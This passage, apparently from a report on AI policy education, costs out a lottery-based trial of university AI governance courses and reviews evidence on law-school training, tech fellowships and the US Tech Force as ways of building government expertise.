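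- Marking: 160 students × 2 tests × 2 markers × 10 minutes = 107 hours, or about $4,300
- Payments: 160 × 2 × $30 = $9,600
- Total: about $13,900, or $3,500 a school

Someone also has to write the memos and get approval from each university's research ethics board. The scores shouldn't count towards anyone's grade.

A follow-up after two years would show whether students retained what they learned and where they work. Students who lose the lottery often join the waiting list and take the course the following year, which would weaken the comparison. The schools could avoid this by holding the lottery among final-year students, since those who lost would graduate without taking the course. That is hard on them, but some students have to miss out anyway when there aren't enough places. The analysis should keep all students in the group the lottery put them in, including those who dropped out.

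At the follow-up, graduates would criticise a third memo during a video call and say what share of their working time they spend on AI policy. If only half reply, each group would have about 40 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations. Graduates with good jobs may be more likely to reply, so the researchers should also look up the public job titles of graduates who don't reply.

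Career effects need far more people than test scores do:

| What the study is trying to detect | Students with usable data in each group |
|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation on the memo | 63 |
| A rise from 20% to 40% in AI policy jobs | About 80 |
| A rise from 20% to 30% in AI policy jobs | About 290 |

Few elective courses double the share of students who enter a field, so the last row is more realistic. That scenario would require 15 schools of this size, even if nobody dropped out. A four-school study could assess learning and perhaps retention fairly well, but it should report job figures as a rough indication at best.

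Pooling also combines four different courses into one average, so if one is excellent and three are useless, the result may hide both facts. The instructors should first agree on some shared content, such as the sessions on test results and definitions, and write the memos to test that content.

### Does legal education teach the wrong things?

*In for the long ride?* (Aidinlis, 2024) argues that British law schools don't prepare students well enough for "responsible tech" jobs, which involve making technology fair and safe. Aidinlis analysed 200 job adverts posted on three specialist job boards between September 2022 and February 2023 and coded the skills they required.

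| Skill | Adverts requiring it |
|---|---|
| Basic technological skills | 67% |
| Soft skills, such as teamwork | 64% |
| Knowledge of data systems | 56.5% |
| Knowledge of the particular sector | 56.5% |
| Advanced technical knowledge | 34% |
| Programming | 31.5% |
| Legal knowledge | 27% |

Most of the law and technology courses Aidinlis looked at seemed to teach mainly legal knowledge, the skill employers asked for least, and often assessed it with essays and exams. He wants more work with computer scientists, more practical projects and more critical thinking. He directs a master's in law and technology, so he is criticising his own field.

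The figures don't show that law students need less law, because the job boards also advertise for campaigners and for engineers, who aren't usually expected to know data protection law. A better test would be to count how many of the 54 adverts that listed legal knowledge also listed technical skills. The adverts also predate the EU AI Act and the American laws on frontier AI, which have created work for people who can interpret them. And adverts list what employers ask for, which may differ from what makes someone good at the job.

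His advice is still sensible. A lawyer who can't follow an engineer's explanation will struggle in these jobs, but only about a third of the adverts listed programming. This fits a course that teaches a few technical concepts and gives students some practice in a mixed team. Replacing the study of statutes with Python lessons would be a mistake.

### Universities and the alternatives

A three-credit university course takes about 127 hours, more than eight times as long as the sessions at Stanford's boot camp. That gives students time to write a bad definition, hear what is wrong with it and write another. They can also learn to read a judgment or a table of test results before anyone depends on their answer. A congressional aide with a hearing in a few days, by contrast, will learn only what the hearing requires and may learn it from a lobbyist.

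People who prefer training on the job can point out that universities are slow. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Law Schools Must Move Faster on Teaching AI in Legal Practice* argues that new courses go through lengthy approvals and committees while the technology changes. The article is about using AI in legal work, but the same committees approve governance courses. A student may also spend a term on frontier-model law and then take a job in housing, while training at work goes to people who need it and can use it the same week.

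Fellowships are quicker than a degree. TechCongress (2026) gives its technologists only three weeks of orientation before they start in congressional offices, which suggests that teaching an engineer how Congress works is faster than training a lawyer as an engineer. But nobody has published a test of how well this orientation prepares fellows, and the offices choose people who are already skilled.

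Governments can also hire technical people directly. The US Tech Force, launched in December 2025, recruits early-career engineers and other technologists for two-year terms. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that only 10 had started by May but about 500 were at work by 17 November, half the goal for the first group. An Energy Department official blamed slow onboarding. The program is still larger than the previous administration's AI Talent Surge, which hired about 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

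A Tech Force engineer can tell an agency that a vendor's test is worthless, which most policy graduates can't do. But the engineer may not know what notice the agency owes someone whose benefits it cuts, and will probably leave after two years. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would help some of these engineers stay, but its sponsor introduced it with only weeks left in the Congress.

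An agency that has to judge a model's test results next month should hire someone who already knows how. It will also need people who can turn those results into a rule that will hold up in court, and they take longer to train. Universities are the best place to train them, provided the teaching concentrates on skills that stay useful, such as reading statutes, questioning evidence and drafting. Short courses can then keep officials up to date.

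Schools can also combine classes with a job. LBJ Washington Center's *Introducing the 11th Cohort of DC Concentration Students* (2026) describes master's students from the University of Texas who spend six months working at policy organisations in Washington while taking evening classes. They can bring a problem from work to class the same day. The design is sensible, but to show that the apprenticeship made students better at policy work, the school would need to compare how they and similar classmates in Austin criticise the same memo.
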